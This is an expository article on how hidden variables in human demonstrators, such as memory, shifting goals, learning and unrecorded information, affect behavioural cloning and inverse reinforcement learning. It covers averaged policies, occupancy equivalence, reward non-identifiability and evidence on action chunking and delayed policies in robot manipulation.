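# Human demonstrators with memory, changing goals and unrecorded information in imitation learning and reward inference

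## The assumption that recorded states explain a person's actions

Imitation learning methods train a computer program to do a task from recordings of a person, the demonstrator, doing it. The recordings contain the situation at each moment and the action the demonstrator took. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to give high probability to the demonstrator's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward function, a numerical description of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, that would explain the actions. Both are useful when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives car driving and conversational systems as examples.

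The standard versions of imitation learning and reward inference assume that a person's action depends only on the recorded state, through a rule that stays the same throughout the data set. This assumption is false in nearly every data set of human behaviour, because people remember things, change their minds, get better with practice and notice things that the sensors don't record.

### States, actions and policies

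A person might steer a robot arm with a joystick to open a kitchen drawer. Roboticists call this teleoperation, and Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, considers it perhaps the most direct form of demonstration. A computer stores the situation and the operator's command at short intervals. Whoever builds the data set decides what to record about the situation. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, stored the pose of the arm's hand, its joints and gripper fingers, the positions of objects, and images from an external camera and from one on each wrist. This record is detailed by the field's standards, but it contains nothing about what the operator was thinking.

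The usual formal description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a). For the drawer, the state is the position and motion of the arm and the drawer, the action is the joystick command, and the transition rule is the physics of motors and runners. The reward might be 1 when the drawer comes open and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. One complete run is a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and its probability is

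p(τ) = p(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Cameras rarely show the whole state. A spoon may have jammed against the frame inside the drawer, where the camera can't see it. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the world still has a Markov state, but the agent receives only an observation of it. Murphy gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. An agent that acts only on the latest observation does worse than it could, so a good agent keeps an internal state and updates it with each new observation.

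Murphy's general framework has three changing quantities: the state of the world, the agent's internal state, and the parameters of the agent's policy, which learning changes more slowly. The plain Markov decision process combines the first two and the observation into a single symbol, s. This is often a reasonable simplification for an engineer designing a well-equipped robot. For a human demonstrator, it means assuming that everything in the person's head that affects the next action is recorded in the data.

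### Where behavioural cloning makes the assumption

Behavioural cloning looks for the policy parameters θ that make the recordings most probable. The starting state and the transition rule do not involve θ, so, as *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) sets out, those factors drop out of p(τ) and only the product of policy terms remains. Taking logarithms gives the objective:

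maximise over θ: Σ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ),

where the sum runs over every step of every recording. In practice programmers flatten the recordings into one heap of state-action pairs and shuffle it. Santana justifies the sum by treating the pairs as independent. He concedes that this ignores the correlations between consecutive actions, and adds that these are less pronounced in small random batches. That is a fair point about the arithmetic of training, but shuffling gives the policy no access to what came before.

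The cloning objective requires less than full independence. By the chain rule of probability, the likelihood of any demonstrator's actions is exactly a product of terms p(aₜ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ) that condition on the entire past. Cloning replaces each term with π_θ(aₜ | sₜ). This is exact if the action is independent of the past given the present state, and otherwise an approximation of unknown quality.

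The same formula relies on two further assumptions. The first is that the rule is stationary, since one θ applies to every step of every recording. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that its policy may depend on the time step in a task of fixed length, as when an operator hurries because ten seconds remain. This exception is harmless, because adding a clock to the recorded state accounts for it. The second assumption is that sₜ, the state stored in the file, is also what the person acted on. *Chronos* (2026), a paper on robot tasks that require memory, states this condition as a requirement that the policy's inputs be sufficient statistics for the expert's decision, meaning that once the inputs are known, nothing else about the past would help to predict the action.

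### Where inverse reinforcement learning makes it

To get from actions back to a reward, one needs a model of how a reward produces actions in the first place. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, name the three most common: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. The Boltzmann model makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

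P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. With β = 1 and two actions worth 4 and 6, Murphy calculates that the person picks the better one with a probability of 88%. The probability falls to 55% if the values are 4.9 and 5.1, and rises to practically 100% if they are 1 and 9. The more reward a mistake would lose, the less likely the person is to make it, which is a good part of the model's appeal.

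*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) builds an inference method on this formula. The method multiplies the Boltzmann probabilities of all recorded actions and combines the product with a prior over reward functions to get a probability for each candidate reward. It produces a distribution rather than a single answer because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Murphy notes that even an optimal policy is optimal for infinitely many reward functions.

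Their paper states that the product requires the expert to follow a stationary policy, which does not vary with time or with earlier actions and observations, and to be trying to maximise reward rather than exploring. Someone who learned the task beforehand meets these conditions, but someone still trying things out does not. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) states the remaining condition, that the record contains the information the expert used, and identifies it as a premise shared by behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning.

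### A demonstrator with a hidden variable

A more accurate description of the demonstrator is π(a | s, z), where the hidden variable z represents anything that influenced the action but is missing from the recorded state. A policy that receives only s can at best match the demonstrator's behaviour averaged over z in each recorded state.

What belongs in z depends on the data set as much as on the person, so the same operator might satisfy the assumption in one data set but not in another that records less. Murphy remarks that adding the past to the state always restores the Markov property. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, accordingly call human experts non-Markovian "with respect to the policy's observations".

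Four kinds of hidden variable account for most of the trouble, and the difference between them lies in how z changes over time.

| Case | What z holds | How z changes | In the drawer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A summary of earlier states and actions | At each step, driven by events in the recording | The operator has already searched the top drawer and moves to the second |
| Changed goal | What the person currently wants | Constant for a stretch, then a jump | Halfway to the cutlery, the operator decides to fetch the scissors |
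| Learning | Skill, or beliefs about the task | Gradual drift, within and across recordings | Early attempts pull at an angle, later ones pull straight |
| Private information | A fact about the world that the record omits | As the world does, often regardless of the recorded events | The operator hears a runner sticking, and the robot has no microphone |

Memory is the mildest case in one respect, because z is a function of earlier parts of the recording. *Chronos* describes two histories that end in the same observation and the same arm position but call for different actions. For example, an arm that has just closed an empty top drawer is back in front of a row of shut drawers, exactly as it was at the start. Keeping count of time also relies on memory, and so does slow reaction, where z is the view from a moment ago. Mandlekar and colleagues list this problem first among their five challenges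 for learning from human data, and note that past actions, the history of the episode and even the teleoperation device may influence what a demonstrator does. Zeng and colleagues argue that human experts are "inevitably non-Markovian". Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that actions in human recordings were easier to predict from an older observation than from the current one. Most cloned robot policies still use only the latest one or two frames.

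A demonstrator's goal can change without any earlier sign in the recording. A phone call can cause the change, for example, and only the later actions reveal it. In the simple case, reinforcement learning uses a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), and the designer supplies the goal g, but a demonstrator doesn't label their goals. In pooled data sets, a hidden variable can also stay constant within each recording but differ between recordings. One of Mandlekar and colleagues' collections holds 300 demonstrations, 50 from each of six operators of unequal skill, and a policy that does not receive the operator's identity has to fit all six with one rule.

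Learning changes the rule by which a person chooses actions. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, observe that people who face a new environment, or who are trying to do a new task well, change their demonstrations as they find out more. For analysis, the stage of learning can be treated as an extra input, z, so that the rule stays fixed while z changes. The order of the recordings then carries information about z, but flattening them into a set of state-action pairs discards that order.

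When a demonstrator has private information, the recorded actions may be the only trace of z. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026), the expert's action depends on the recorded state and on an unrecorded state from the previous step. The paper's example is the friction between tyre and road, which changes slowly and which no instrument measures directly. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes hidden influences that the expert perceives from those the expert does not. Only the former are private information, such as seasonal patterns known only to the experts, and they affect both the decision and the reward. The others are noise that disturbs states and actions and can create misleading correlations between them.

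Real episodes combine these cases. For example, an operator who pulls harder because they heard the runner stick a minute ago is acting on a memory of something the recording doesn't include.

### Memory, history-dependent worlds and random error

Robot learning researchers use "non-Markovian" to describe both demonstrators and environments, but these are separate properties. Zeng and colleagues define an environment as Markovian if the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, and a demonstrator as Markovian if their action depends only on the current observation. Lazzati and colleagues allow both conditions to fail in their formal set-up.

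The environment and the person can each violate the Markov assumption without the other doing so. Suppose the drawer has a push latch that releases on one push and locks on the next, and the record does not show the latch. The effect of a push then depends on earlier pushes, even if the operator reacts only to the current picture. Now suppose every part of the drawer is visible, but the operator alternates between the left and right handles out of habit. The environment is Markovian in this case, but the operator's choice depends on which handle they used last. A latch sensor would fix only the first problem. The two problems tend to occur together, because a competent person has good reason to remember past events when parts of the world are hidden.

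An operator who makes purely random errors, such as a hand slip at one step in twenty regardless of what happened before, still follows a stationary Markov policy. The slips only spread π(a | s) over more actions. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show that the Boltzmann model allows only this kind of error. Dividing the probability of a trajectory up to and including the current action by its probability up to the current state cancels every earlier factor. This leaves π(aₜ | sₜ), so under the model past actions do not help predict the next one.

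They illustrate the consequence with a person who walks to work by route A four days running although route B is better. If the reward is known, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence. If the model gives route A a 12% chance each day, four in a row has a probability of about one in 5,000, yet the forecast for day five remains 12%. In a town where 12% of commuters always take route A out of habit and everyone else always takes B, the share on route A on any single day is the same. But a randomly chosen commuter there has a 12% chance of taking A four days in a row, and one who has done so will certainly take it on the fifth. Single-day records that are not linked by commuter cannot distinguish these two cases.

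Adjusting β does not help, since it changes only the daily percentage. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that choice is completely random when β is zero and perfectly optimal when β is infinite, and argues that this kind of noise cannot capture all the ways people fall short of optimal action. Behavioural cloning can reproduce a mistake that a person makes every time in the same state, because its π(a | s) can take any shape, whereas Boltzmann-based inference has to attribute the mistake to chance or to an odd preference. But both methods treat any variation that remains once s is known as an independent random draw at each step.

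Laidlaw and Dragan address this while keeping the exponential formula, which they apply to whole policies. In their model, a person draws one policy, with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its expected return, and then sticks to it. After seeing someone take route A for four days, the model predicts route A. In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, it predicted human play far more accurately than the ordinary Boltzmann model and about as well as a cloned policy that had learned from much more human data. Because the person draws a policy only once, the model suits settled habits but does not cover an operator who changes goals midway or is still learning how the drawer works.

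## What a fixed policy or reward fits when a variable is missing

Behavioural cloning applied to the town where 12% of commuters always take route A would produce a policy that takes route A on 12% of days. No resident behaves like that, even though the training worked correctly. With enough data, maximum-likelihood cloning always converges to an average of this kind, and standard reward inference converges to a reward that explains the same average.

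### The averaged policy

Let d(s) be the share of recorded steps spent in state s, and let π̄(a | s) be the share of those steps at which the demonstrator took action a. With unlimited data, the cloning objective per step becomes

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π̄(a | s) log π_θ(a | s).

In each state, the inner sum equals minus the entropy of π̄, which does not involve θ, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π_θ from π̄. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. A policy flexible enough to represent π̄ therefore converges to it. In terms of the hidden variable z,

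π̄(a | s) = E[π(a | s, z) | s] = Σ_z p(z | s) π(a | s, z).

In a small problem, one can find this averaged policy, π̄, by counting. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) estimates a policy as the number of times the person took action a in state s, divided by the number of visits to s. This ratio converges to the person's rule if the rule is fixed, but if the person has a hidden variable, the ratio taken over many independent recordings converges to π̄.

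The weights p(z | s) are shares of recorded steps, not shares of people. Suppose two operators each supply half of the drawer recordings. One pulls as soon as the gripper closes on the handle, while the other waits four steps and pulls on the fifth. Each pair of recordings then contains six steps in that state, five of them from the slow operator, and two pulls. The slow operator therefore has a weight of 5/6, and the averaged policy pulls with probability 1/3 at each step, even though half the operators pull at once.

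The average is over action probabilities, not joystick commands. If demonstrators reach for the left handle in half the recordings and the right handle in the other half, the averaged policy picks each handle half the time. A network trained with squared error to output a single command would instead aim between the handles.

Averaging can help when the hidden variable is the demonstrator's identity and people make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to language models trained on text by several experts, weighting each expert by how likely the input is to have come from them. They simulated experts who each knew only a fraction of the facts in an artificial knowledge graph and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of queries correctly when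 it always gave its most likely answer, but was only about as accurate as a single expert when it sampled answers according to their probabilities. Always choosing the most likely action can fail elsewhere. At the drawer handle, that action is to wait, so a robot that always took it would never pull.

### Why expected visits survive

A policy's occupancy is how often, on average, it visits each state and takes each action there. Under fairly mild conditions, the averaged policy has the same occupancy as the demonstrator, even if the demonstrator's actions depended on the entire past.

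Derman and Strauch (1966) proved the classical result in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*. For any rule that uses the full history, they construct one that uses only the current state and the time step, yet gives every state-action pair the same probability at every step. In state s at time t, the new rule takes each action as often as the original does in that state at that time. The proof is by induction, with both rules starting in the same state. If their state-action probabilities agree at one step, their state probabilities agree at the next, because both rules face the same transition probabilities. The state-action probabilities then agree at that step too, because the new rule copies the original's action frequencies in each state. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) calls this the Derman-Strauch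 Lemma.

Cloned policies rarely receive a clock, so the version for stationary policies matters more in practice. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the demonstrator takes action a in state s over a whole run, and let x(s) be the expected number of visits to s. The averaged policy is then π̄(a | s) = x(s, a) / x(s). Visits have to balance, because a run can only be in a state by starting there or arriving from somewhere:

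x(s′) = p(s₀ = s′) + Σₛ,ₐ x(s) π̄(a | s) p(s′ | s, a).

The demonstrator's visits and the averaged policy's visits both satisfy this equation. For tasks that are sure to end after a finite expected time, the equation has only one solution on the states the demonstrator visits, so their visits are equal. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) states the theorem for such tasks and credits it to Feinberg and Rothblum. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, cite Puterman's 1994 textbook for the general claim that every policy has a Markov counterpart with the same occupancy. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, extend the equivalence to continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot arm.

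If a task's reward adds up over states and actions, its expected total is Σ x(s, a) R(s, a), which depends on the policy only through its occupancy x. The averaged policy has the same occupancy as the demonstrator, so it gets the same expected total reward whatever R is. At the drawer handle, a policy that pulls with probability 1/3 stays for three steps on average, which is the mean of one operator's one step and the other's five.

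### Where the result stops

The proof requires the environment to be Markovian in the recorded state. The drawer with an unrecorded push latch violates this condition, and so does an operator who reacts to something the learner cannot see if it also affects what happens next.

RL Theory's lecture notes, *The Fundamental Theorem*, stress that the matching Markov policy also depends on how runs begin. A robot that starts somewhere else is not guaranteed to match the demonstrator's visits from there. Discounting also changes the average. Shuffled training data count every step equally, so cloning preserves undiscounted totals. If later rewards count for less, the matching policy gives more weight to early visits, and learning it requires weighting each training example by the discount at its time step.

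Laroche and Tachet Des Combes also show that the equivalence can fail when expected visits are infinite. Suppose operators toss a coin on reaching the drawer and either open it at once or leave it shut forever, so that half the drawers stay shut. No stationary policy can reproduce this, because it will eventually open every drawer if its probability of opening one at each step is positive, and will open none if that probability is zero. A policy with a clock can reproduce it by opening the drawer with probability 1/2 at the first step and never afterwards. Derman and Strauch likewise note that history-dependent rules can produce long-run averages that no stationary rule can, while rules with a clock can produce all of them.

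All of this applies to the exact averaged policy. A network trained on a few hundred recordings only approximates that policy, and its errors can lead to states that appear in none of the demonstrations.

### What averaging loses

Policies with equal expected visits can still differ in the order of their actions. The operator who alternates between the left and right handles never uses the same one twice in a row. The averaged policy chooses each handle with probability one half every time, so it often repeats the previous choice.

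Averaging also changes how long pauses last. If every operator waits exactly ten steps before pulling, the averaged policy pulls with a probability of 1/10 at each step. The mean wait is still ten steps, but the policy pulls at the first opportunity in 10% of runs and is still waiting after twenty steps in 12%. Lazzati and colleagues found pauses of this kind in recorded human demonstrations of a drawer task.

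The total reward can also become more variable, even for a policy with a clock. Lazzati and Metelli compare the policy's distribution of total reward with the demonstrator's using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount the totals must shift to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that in some three-step task, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, every Markov policy is at least 0.5 away from the demonstrator.

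A simple case produces a gap of this size. Suppose the first step gives no reward and chance decides whether the second gives 0 or 1. Both outcomes lead to the same state, where the demonstrator collects a further 1 only if the second step gave 0, so the demonstrator's total is always 1. The averaged policy collects the last reward half the time, whatever the second step gave, so its total is 0 in a quarter of runs, 1 in half and 2 in a quarter. The mean is still 1, but the total now varies, which an investor or driver who was avoiding risk would not have chosen.

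Adding the right quantity to the state recovers what was lost. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy which receives the state, the time step and the reward accumulated so far can match the demonstrator's distribution of total reward. Finding this policy involves averaging the demonstrator's actions separately for each accumulated amount. This requires knowing the reward, and the number of possible amounts can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Lazzati and Metelli limit this growth by rounding each reward to a multiple of θ, which adds an error of at most Hθ in a task of H steps.

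### A walker who never turns round

Lazzati and colleagues describe a task that the demonstrator always completes in time but the averaged policy does not, even with unlimited data. A walker starts at a uniformly random inner position on a line of n positions and succeeds by reaching either end. The demonstrator picks left or right with equal probability at the first step and keeps going that way, so every demonstration ends within n steps. The data set records the position but not the chosen direction.

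A right-moving demonstrator passes position x if it started at x or to the left of x, which covers x − 1 inner positions, and a left-moving demonstrator passes x if it started at x or to the right, which covers n − x. The averaged policy therefore moves right with probability (x − 1)/(n − 1), or about x/n. Near an end it usually moves towards that end, and in the middle it moves left or right with nearly equal probability at every step.

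The demonstrator and the averaged policy have the same expected visits, as the theorem requires. Each makes about half a visit per run to every inner position and takes (n − 1)/2 steps on average. Lazzati and colleagues describe the learned policy's occupancy as significantly different, which is true of the walker's position at a particular step or of visits up to a deadline, but not of expected total visits over complete runs.

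The difference is in how long individual runs last. Let w = 2x/n − 1 be the walker's position relative to the centre, with −1 at the left end and 1 at the right. Each step of the averaged policy changes w by 2w/n on average, so w grows by a factor of about e² over n steps. On a long line, the random fluctuations around this drift become negligible, so a walker that starts with w between −e⁻² and e⁻² has not reached an end after n steps. Because starts are uniform, this happens in e⁻² of runs, or 13.5%, which agrees with the success rate of 1 − e⁻² that Lazzati and colleagues give for a deadline of n steps. With 1,000 positions, the runs that miss the deadline mostly start between positions 432 and 568.

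| With 1,000 positions | Demonstrator | Averaged policy | Averaged policy with a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean steps to an end, over all starts | About 500 | About 500 | About 500 |
| Runs longer than 1,000 steps | None | 13.5% | None |
| Steps to an end from position 100 | 99 or 900 | Usually about 110 | Usually about 200 |
| Runs from position 100 that finish on the right | Half | Almost none | Almost none |

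The means in the first row are equal, but the times differ widely between starting points. From position 100, the averaged policy finishes much sooner than the demonstrator's average of about 500 steps, because it almost never crosses the line. From position 450, it typically takes about 1,150 steps, whereas the demonstrator never takes more than 550. A designer who tested the cloned policy only from near the centre would wrongly conclude that it is much slower on average than the demonstrator, and testing only from near an end would lead to the opposite mistake.

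A clock helps because the time step can rule out a direction. A walker at position 40 after 300 steps must be moving left, since a right-moving demonstrator would be past position 300 by then. A policy that receives both the position and the time step chooses at random only while both directions are possible, then settles on one early enough to finish within n steps. Derman and Strauch's result guarantees that the distribution of positions at each step, and so of finishing times, matches the demonstrator's. But Lazzati and colleagues point out that the individual paths still differ. From position 100, a walker following the policy with a clock moves back and forth for about 100 steps and then almost always leaves by the left.

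This problem does not arise if every run starts at the centre. Only right-moving demonstrators then appear to the right of the centre, and only left-moving ones to the left, so the position determines the direction. The averaged policy picks a direction at random once, at the centre, and keeps going that way, as the demonstrator does. Omitting a variable causes no error where the recorded state already determines it.

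### A reward that fits any averaged policy

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same limitation. Its entropy-regularised form assumes that a person maximises expected reward plus λ times the entropy, or randomness, of their choices, where λ corresponds to 1/β in the Boltzmann model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses a standard version of the method, which looks for the reward that minimises the difference between the best regularised return achievable under that reward and the reward that the recorded behaviour collects. The recordings affect this difference only through the frequency of each state-action pair at each step. Two demonstrators with the same frequencies therefore lead to the same inferred reward, even if one follows a long plan and the other acts at random.

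One might hope that no sensible reward would fit the coin-tosser, so that a poor fit would give the problem away. Cao and colleagues prove that a perfect fit always exists if the policy gives every action a positive probability. For any such policy π̄, discount factor γ and function v(s), the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π̄(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes π̄ optimal under the entropy-regularised model. Setting v to zero and λ to 1 leaves r(s, a) = log π̄(a | s).

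With λ = 1, the model's value function satisfies V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]), and the person takes each action with probability exp(r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)). If V = 0 everywhere, the sum becomes Σₐ π̄(a | s) = 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the equation holds and the action probabilities are exactly π̄(a | s). A similar construction works for the Boltzmann model with ordinary optimal values. It sets Q(s, a) to (1/β) log π̄(a | s) and defines the reward as Q(s, a) minus the discounted expected maximum of Q in the next state.

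Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that entropy-regularised reward inference and maximum-likelihood cloning are equivalent optimisation problems if the candidate rewards are the scaled log-probabilities of a class of policies. This holds with finite data as well as in the limit of infinite data. Inferring an unrestricted reward therefore protects against a hidden variable no better than cloning does.

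In the line world with uniform starts, the formula gives a step to the right from position 100 of 1,000 a reward of −2.31 and a step to the left −0.10. At the centre, both are about −0.69. These rewards imply an aversion to walking inwards that grows stronger towards the ends. The demonstrators have no such aversion, and half of those who start at position 100 walk all the way to the far end. With a central start, the averaged policy gives some actions a probability of zero, so the formula would give them a reward of minus infinity. Using a large enough finite penalty instead reproduces the averaged policy as closely as desired.

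The problem appears when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues argue that people often infer a reward to predict behaviour in new circumstances. But V = 0 solves the equation for log π̄ whatever the transition rule is. If someone walls off the left end of the line, this reward still predicts that a walker near it will keep trying to go left. Other choices of v give different predictions but fit the original data equally well, since v can take any value at each state. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same person in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, assuming that the person follows the entropy-regularised model.

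Economists face the same difficulty when they infer preferences from a series of choices. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) calls it well known that the unrestricted model "has no empirical content", because it can rationalise any choice data. The model becomes testable under exclusion restrictions, which assume that certain states or actions carry the same immediate reward.

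In the line world, such a restriction makes the model testable. Suppose an analyst assumes that every step carries the same penalty and that both ends are equally valuable. Without discounting, the entropy-regularised model predicts one of two patterns on a long line. The walker either moves at nearly even odds everywhere, or favours the nearer end by odds that hardly change outside a short stretch around the centre. The recorded frequency of moving right climbs steadily from almost 0 at one end to almost 1 at the other, so the analyst can reject the restricted model, but can't tell from this whether the assumption about penalties or the one about memory was wrong. The order of the recorded steps is more informative, because the fitted model predicts frequent reversals and the demonstrator never makes one.

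## Pauses, delayed reactions and action chunking

Averaging discards the order of a demonstrator's actions, but a policy with a memory of earlier observations can recover some of it. In their 2021 study and benchmark, robomimic, Mandlekar and colleagues measured how much such memory helps by comparing ordinary behavioural cloning with a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The demonstrations came from one experienced operator, six operators of mixed skill, or a reinforcement learning program at various stages of its training.

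| Task | Demonstrator | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can (move a drink can between bins) | Program | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Can | One operator | 95.3% | 100% |
| Can | Six operators | 86.0% | 100% |
| Square (put a nut on a rod) | One operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Square | Six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Transport (two arms pass a hammer) | One operator | 17.3% | 71.3% |
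| Transport | Six operators | 11.3% | 65.3% |
| Tool Hang (assemble a frame, hang a wrench) | One operator | 29.3% | 19.3% |
| Tool Hang, from camera images | One operator | 20.0% | 67.3% |

Except in the last row, the policies received exact object positions instead of images. Memory added only a few points on the program's data and up to 54 points on human data. This fits the idea that people, unlike programs, rely on the past, but the comparison is rough. The program could solve only the two easiest tasks, so there is no machine data for Transport or Tool Hang. The program's data also mix runs from different stages of training, and the stage is a hidden variable. With six operators, a recurrent network may gain simply because an operator's first movements reveal their skill. The study also doesn't explain why memory lowered success on Tool Hang when the policy received object positions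 but more than tripled it with images.

### A ten-frame pause

Suppose an operator closes the gripper on a drawer handle, pauses for ten frames to be sure of the grip, and then pulls. If nothing in the recorded state changes during the pause, the recording contains eleven identical frames, ten labelled "wait" and one labelled "pull". The averaged policy therefore pulls with probability 1/11 at each frame. A robot that always takes the most likely action never pulls. If it samples actions instead, the average wait is still ten frames, but in (10/11)³⁰ of runs, or about 6%, the robot is still waiting after 30.

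Giving the policy the previous frame as well barely helps. The first frame of the pause becomes recognisable, because the gripper was still moving one frame earlier, but the other ten still look alike. The policy pulls with probability 1/10 whenever it sees one of those, and in 4.7% of runs it has still not pulled after 30 frames. It needs the last eleven frames to time the pull correctly from observations alone.

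Most robot policies use action chunking instead. They predict several future actions at once and carry out some or all of them before taking in a new observation. The number they carry out is called the execution horizon. ACT and Diffusion Policy introduced the technique in its current form in 2023, and Lazzati and colleagues know of almost no large robot policy since then that doesn't use it.

The robot can reproduce the pause exactly if it predicts just before the gripper stops and the chunk is long enough to cover both the wait and the pull. A prediction made during the pause is less reliable because the frame doesn't show how much of the wait remains. Anything from zero to ten more frames is equally likely. With an execution horizon of five, 5 of the 11 possible chunks include the pull, so a robot that starts predicting on the first frame of the pause is still waiting after 30 frames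 in (6/11)⁶ of runs, or 2.6%. With a horizon of ten, the figure is below 0.1%. But the average wait falls to 8 frames with a horizon of five and to 5.5 with a horizon of ten, so the robot often pulls too early.

A delayed policy chooses one action at a time, but from an observation several frames old, like a person with slow reactions. With a delay of eleven frames, it starts the pull based on a frame recorded before the gripper stopped, so it can time the pause correctly. The ambiguous observations from the pause now arrive after the pull has begun. This does no harm if the pull is steady, because the correct action is the same in all of those frames.

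Even a shorter delay prevents an endless stall. If we pick a random frame of the pause, the operator is pulling five steps later in 6 cases out of 11. A stalled robot with a five-step delay will therefore start to pull if it always takes the most likely action.

### Predicting human actions from older observations

Lazzati and colleagues looked for such delays in Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, recorded at 20 steps per second. They trained a network on half of the demonstrations to predict the next twenty actions from camera images, and tested it on the other half. The network predicted actions best from the observation ten steps (half a second) earlier. Every delay shorter than 18 steps gave a smaller error than no delay.

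If the demonstrators had acted on the current observation alone, an older observation could not have contained more information about their actions than the current one. The experiment measured a trained network's errors, which is not quite the same as measuring information, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the demonstrators' actions depended partly on the past.

In one Libero-90 task, the robot has to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet. The arm moves down, grips the handle and then changes direction. Human demonstrators pause for several steps at this point, which Lazzati and colleagues call a decision boundary. On a held-out demonstration, predictions from the current observation were about as accurate as delayed predictions, except around step 80, when the demonstrator paused and the undelayed predictions had a much higher error. When the undelayed policy controlled the robot,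 it strayed from the demonstrated motion at the same point and reached states that the training data did not cover.

They then trained new networks on all the demonstrations and used each one to control the robot in three ways. Success on Libero-90 was 68.9% when the robot based each action on the current observation, 89.2% when it carried out actions in chunks of ten, and 94.0% when it based each action on the observation five steps earlier. On Libero-10, a separate set of ten tasks, success rose from 19.2% without a delay to 86.7% with a delay of five steps, then fell to 64.1% with a delay of fifteen.

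The result for delayed policies counts against a common explanation of chunking, that it keeps consecutive actions consistent with one another. Delayed policies make a new prediction at every step. In another test, Lazzati and colleagues drew each of ten consecutive actions from a separate prediction, using the same past observation that a chunk would have used. The success rate was 93.5% on Libero-90, higher than with ordinary chunks, and 75.2% on Tool Hang, the same as with ordinary chunks.

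Lazzati and colleagues found that a single delayed action was easier to predict than a whole chunk, and that acting on it worked at least as well on Libero-90. But *Don't Throw Away the Tail* (2026), a later paper that proposes a way to carry out more of each predicted chunk, cites them for the view that a motion is better predicted as a whole than one action at a time.

Consistency may still matter elsewhere. The trained networks rarely predicted more than one distinct action for the same observation, so separate predictions seldom conflicted. They might conflict more often if half the demonstrators had reached for the left handle and half for the right. Lazzati and colleagues also found that delayed policies did not match chunking at 50 to 60 actions per second. Treating five consecutive commands as one action improved performance considerably. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people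 adjust visually guided movements only two to ten times per second, so at a high recording rate many consecutive commands belong to the same adjustment.

Some indirect evidence about pauses comes from π0.5, a large robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. When Lazzati and colleagues ran a version trained on Libero without chunks or delays, it succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts, depending on the task set. Their own networks succeeded in 20% to 63% under the same conditions. They conjecture that this is partly because π0.5's developers removed pauses from the training data. But the models and their training also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pauses.

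### Gains that memory does not explain

Results on Libero-90 suggest that hidden memory isn't the whole explanation for chunking's success. If it were, chunking would help most on the tasks where the past matters most. Lazzati and colleagues compared how much the best delay reduced prediction error on each task with how much chunking improved success, and found little correlation. On several tasks, the current observation predicted actions about as well as an older one, but chunking still raised success substantially.

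The measure may account for part of this because it averages the error over whole recordings. A pause of a few frames hardly changes that average, even if it determines whether the robot opens the drawer. But this does not explain large gains on tasks where the past does not seem to matter, so chunking probably has other benefits.

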